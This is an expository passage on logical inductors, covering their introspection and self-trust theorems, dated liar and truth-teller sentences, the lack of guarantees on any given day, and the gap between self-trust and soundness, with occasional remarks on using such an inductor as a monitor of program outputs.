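The introspection theorem concerns a whole sequence of such statements. Suppose a program can efficiently write out the sentences φ₁, φ₂ and so on. For each day n, choose a lower bound aₙ and an upper bound bₙ by an efficient rule, which may depend continuously on the market's own prices. Choose also an efficiently computable sequence of positive rational margins δₙ that tends to 0. Then there are errors εₙ, also tending to 0, such that on every day n:

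- If Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the price of "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" is above 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the wider range from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, the price of that statement is below εₙ.

For example, the bounds might be 0.6 and 0.8, with a margin of 0.001 on day 1,000. If the price of φ₁₀₀₀ is 0.75 and the error for that day is small, the inductor gives a price close to 1 to the statement that this price lies between 0.6 and 0.8. If the price is 0.6004, the theorem does not apply, because the price is within 0.001 of the lower bound. The probabilistic reflection principle has no such margins or errors, but no program can compute a distribution that satisfies it.

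This kind of monitor can therefore accurately report the probability it assigns to a verdict, even when that probability is near 0.5.

### A liar sentence with a date

By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence χₙ for each day n that states:

The price of χₙ on day n is below 0.7.

Unlike the classical liar, each of these sentences is plainly true or false, because the algorithm produces a price on day n and anyone who runs it can check whether that price is below 0.7. The difficulty is giving χₙ a good price on day n itself.

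Suppose the price is 0.6 on infinitely many of these days. On each such day χₙ is true, so a trader can buy one share for $0.60, wait until the deductive process has worked out that day's price and the share is worth $1, and then buy again the next time the price is 0.6. It makes $0.40 each time and never has more than $0.60 at risk in open trades. If the price is 0.8 infinitely often, χₙ is false on those days, so a trader can sell a share for $0.80 and never pay anything out. Until the sentence is settled, the most it can lose is $0.20.

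To keep its orders continuous, the trader can reduce them as the price approaches 0.7. Suppose it orders a full share when the price is at least 0.05 away from 0.7, and proportionally less when it is nearer:

| Price of χₙ on day n | Is χₙ true? | Order | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Yes | Buy 1 share | $0.40 |
| 0.69 | Yes | Buy 0.2 of a share | $0.062 |
| 0.699 | Yes | Buy 0.02 of a share | $0.006 |
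| 0.71 | No | Sell 0.2 of a share | $0.142 |
| 0.8 | No | Sell 1 share | $0.80 |

If the price stays at 0.69, the small profits still add up without limit. To prevent this, the price must approach 0.7. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every rational threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, the price on day n of the sentence "my price on day n is below p" tends to p.

A share bought just below the threshold, at $0.699, still gains about $0.30, so a trader who could tell exactly which side of 0.7 the price was on would make a large profit. Traders see the price, but continuity prevents them from acting on arbitrarily small differences in it. They also have no other efficient way to predict which side it is on. If the price were always slightly below 0.7 on even-numbered days, for instance, a trader could buy on those days and gain about $0.30 a share. MIRI describes the prices as oscillating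 pseudorandomly around the threshold, with no polynomial-time way to tell which side each one is on.

The proportion of true sentences among χ₁ to χₙ must also keep returning close to 0.7 as n grows, and if it converges, it converges to 0.7. So the price is a sensible forecast for anyone who cannot work out its last digits. A reflective oracle answers its liar machine at random, but this algorithm is deterministic. It produces a price such as 0.69998, which makes χₙ true. Once the deductive process has confirmed this, the price of χₙ on later days tends to 1.

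The truth-teller has no single answer here either. Let τₙ be the sentence "the price of τₙ on day n is above 0.5". If that price were 0.8 on infinitely many days, τₙ would be true on those days and traders would profit by buying it. If it were 0.2 on infinitely many days, they would profit by selling. The price on late days must therefore be close to 0, 0.5 or 1. These are also the fixed points for the trader in the earlier table that buys x − 0.5 shares. If that is the only trader, the choice among them depends on which acceptable price the search finds first.

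### Trusting later prices

A logical inductor satisfies two approximate versions of van Fraassen's principle about trusting one's future credences. Both compare its credences on day n with those on a later day f(n), such as n + 1 or 2ⁿ, where a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n) itself.

The first version concerns averages. For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ, the difference between the price of φₙ on day n and the inductor's expectation that day of its price on day f(n) tends to 0. Suppose φₙ states that the nth program on some list produces a forbidden output within 2ⁿ steps. If the inductor assigns equal probability to later prices of 0.9 and 0.3, today's price should be close to 0.6. If today's prices kept falling short of the later ones, a trader could profit by buying early and selling late.

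The second version, the self-trust theorem, is conditional. Roughly, today's probability of φₙ, given that its later price will be above p, is at least p. So even if the inductor currently assigns a low probability to a forbidden output, it assigns a probability of at least 95 per cent given that the later price will exceed 0.95. This is weaker than the soundness claim that Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving, because a high later price is treated only as strong evidence for φₙ.

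The exact statement has to allow for sentences about the later price, where trusting that price without exception would be a mistake. Let φₙ state that its own price on day f(n) will be below 0.5. Given that this price will be 0.5 or more, φₙ is certainly false, so its probability should be 0, not 0.5. The inductor's price for "φₙ is true and its later price is at least 0.5" tends to 0, as it should.

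Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the sharp condition with a sliding weight w. It is 0 if the later price is at most pₙ, rises steadily to 1 as the price goes from pₙ to pₙ + δₙ, and is 1 for higher prices. The δₙ are any efficiently computable sequence of positive rationals, and an efficient rule chooses the thresholds pₙ, as it did the bounds for introspection. Write Eₙ for expected values on day n, and let the number 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem states that

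Eₙ(1(φₙ) · w) ≥ pₙ · Eₙ(w) − eₙ,

for some errors eₙ that tend to 0. In the liar-like example, w is above 0 only when φₙ is false, so the left side tends to 0. The right side must do so too, which means that the inductor expects its later price to exceed 0.5 by very little compared with δₙ, if at all.

The errors matter most when the condition is unlikely. Suppose pₙ is 0.95 and eₙ is 0.01. If Eₙ(w) is 0.4, the left side is at least 0.38 − 0.01 = 0.37, and dividing by 0.4 gives a conditional probability of at least 0.925. If Eₙ(w) is only 0.02, the bound falls to 0.45. If a monitor assigns a very low probability to changing its verdict, the guarantee may therefore support little trust in the changed verdict.

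### No guarantee for a given day

All these theorems describe what happens in the long run. A logical inductor still meets the criterion if we replace its prices for the first million days with 0 for every sentence, because traders can make only a finite amount of money during those days, however large. The errors in the introspection and self-trust theorems can be arbitrarily large on any particular day, so neither theorem guarantees that the monitor's report today is accurate.

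We also can't compute in advance how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to 1. Suppose a program could calculate, for each sentence A and each whole number b, a day after which the price of A would stay above 1 − 1/b if A were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence A is a theorem by running two searches at once. One looks for a proof of A. The other looks for some b and a day after the calculated one on which the price of A is 1 − 1/b or less. If A is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so the second succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of a theory that includes arithmetic, so the supposed program can't exist.

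The algorithm is also impractical to run, since it searches through lists of prices by brute force against an ever-growing firm of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend it for practical use, and they left open whether a version with a few simple traders and a limited subject would work well. The algorithm also cannot focus on one question, which a monitor would need to do if it had to judge a particular program by a deadline.

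A faster algorithm could save only some of this computing time. If a polynomial-time program could compute the prices of the liar-like sentences χₙ, a trader could run it, see which side of 0.7 each price was on, and exploit the inductor by buying or selling accordingly. So no logical inductor can compute these prices in polynomial time. The same argument shows that a trader with enough time to run the inductor can exploit it. Unlike the predictor with a reflective oracle, the inductor is therefore guaranteed to withstand only rivals with less computing time than it has.

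Trust in later prices is also different from soundness, because it does not depend on whether the underlying theory is true. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". Suppose the deductive process uses Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This theory is consistent, so the theorems on introspection and self-trust still apply. The price of the false axiom tends to 1, and the inductor expects its later prices to agree. Yet for any computable function f and large n, the inductor is also nearly certain on day n that no proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from Peano arithmetic.
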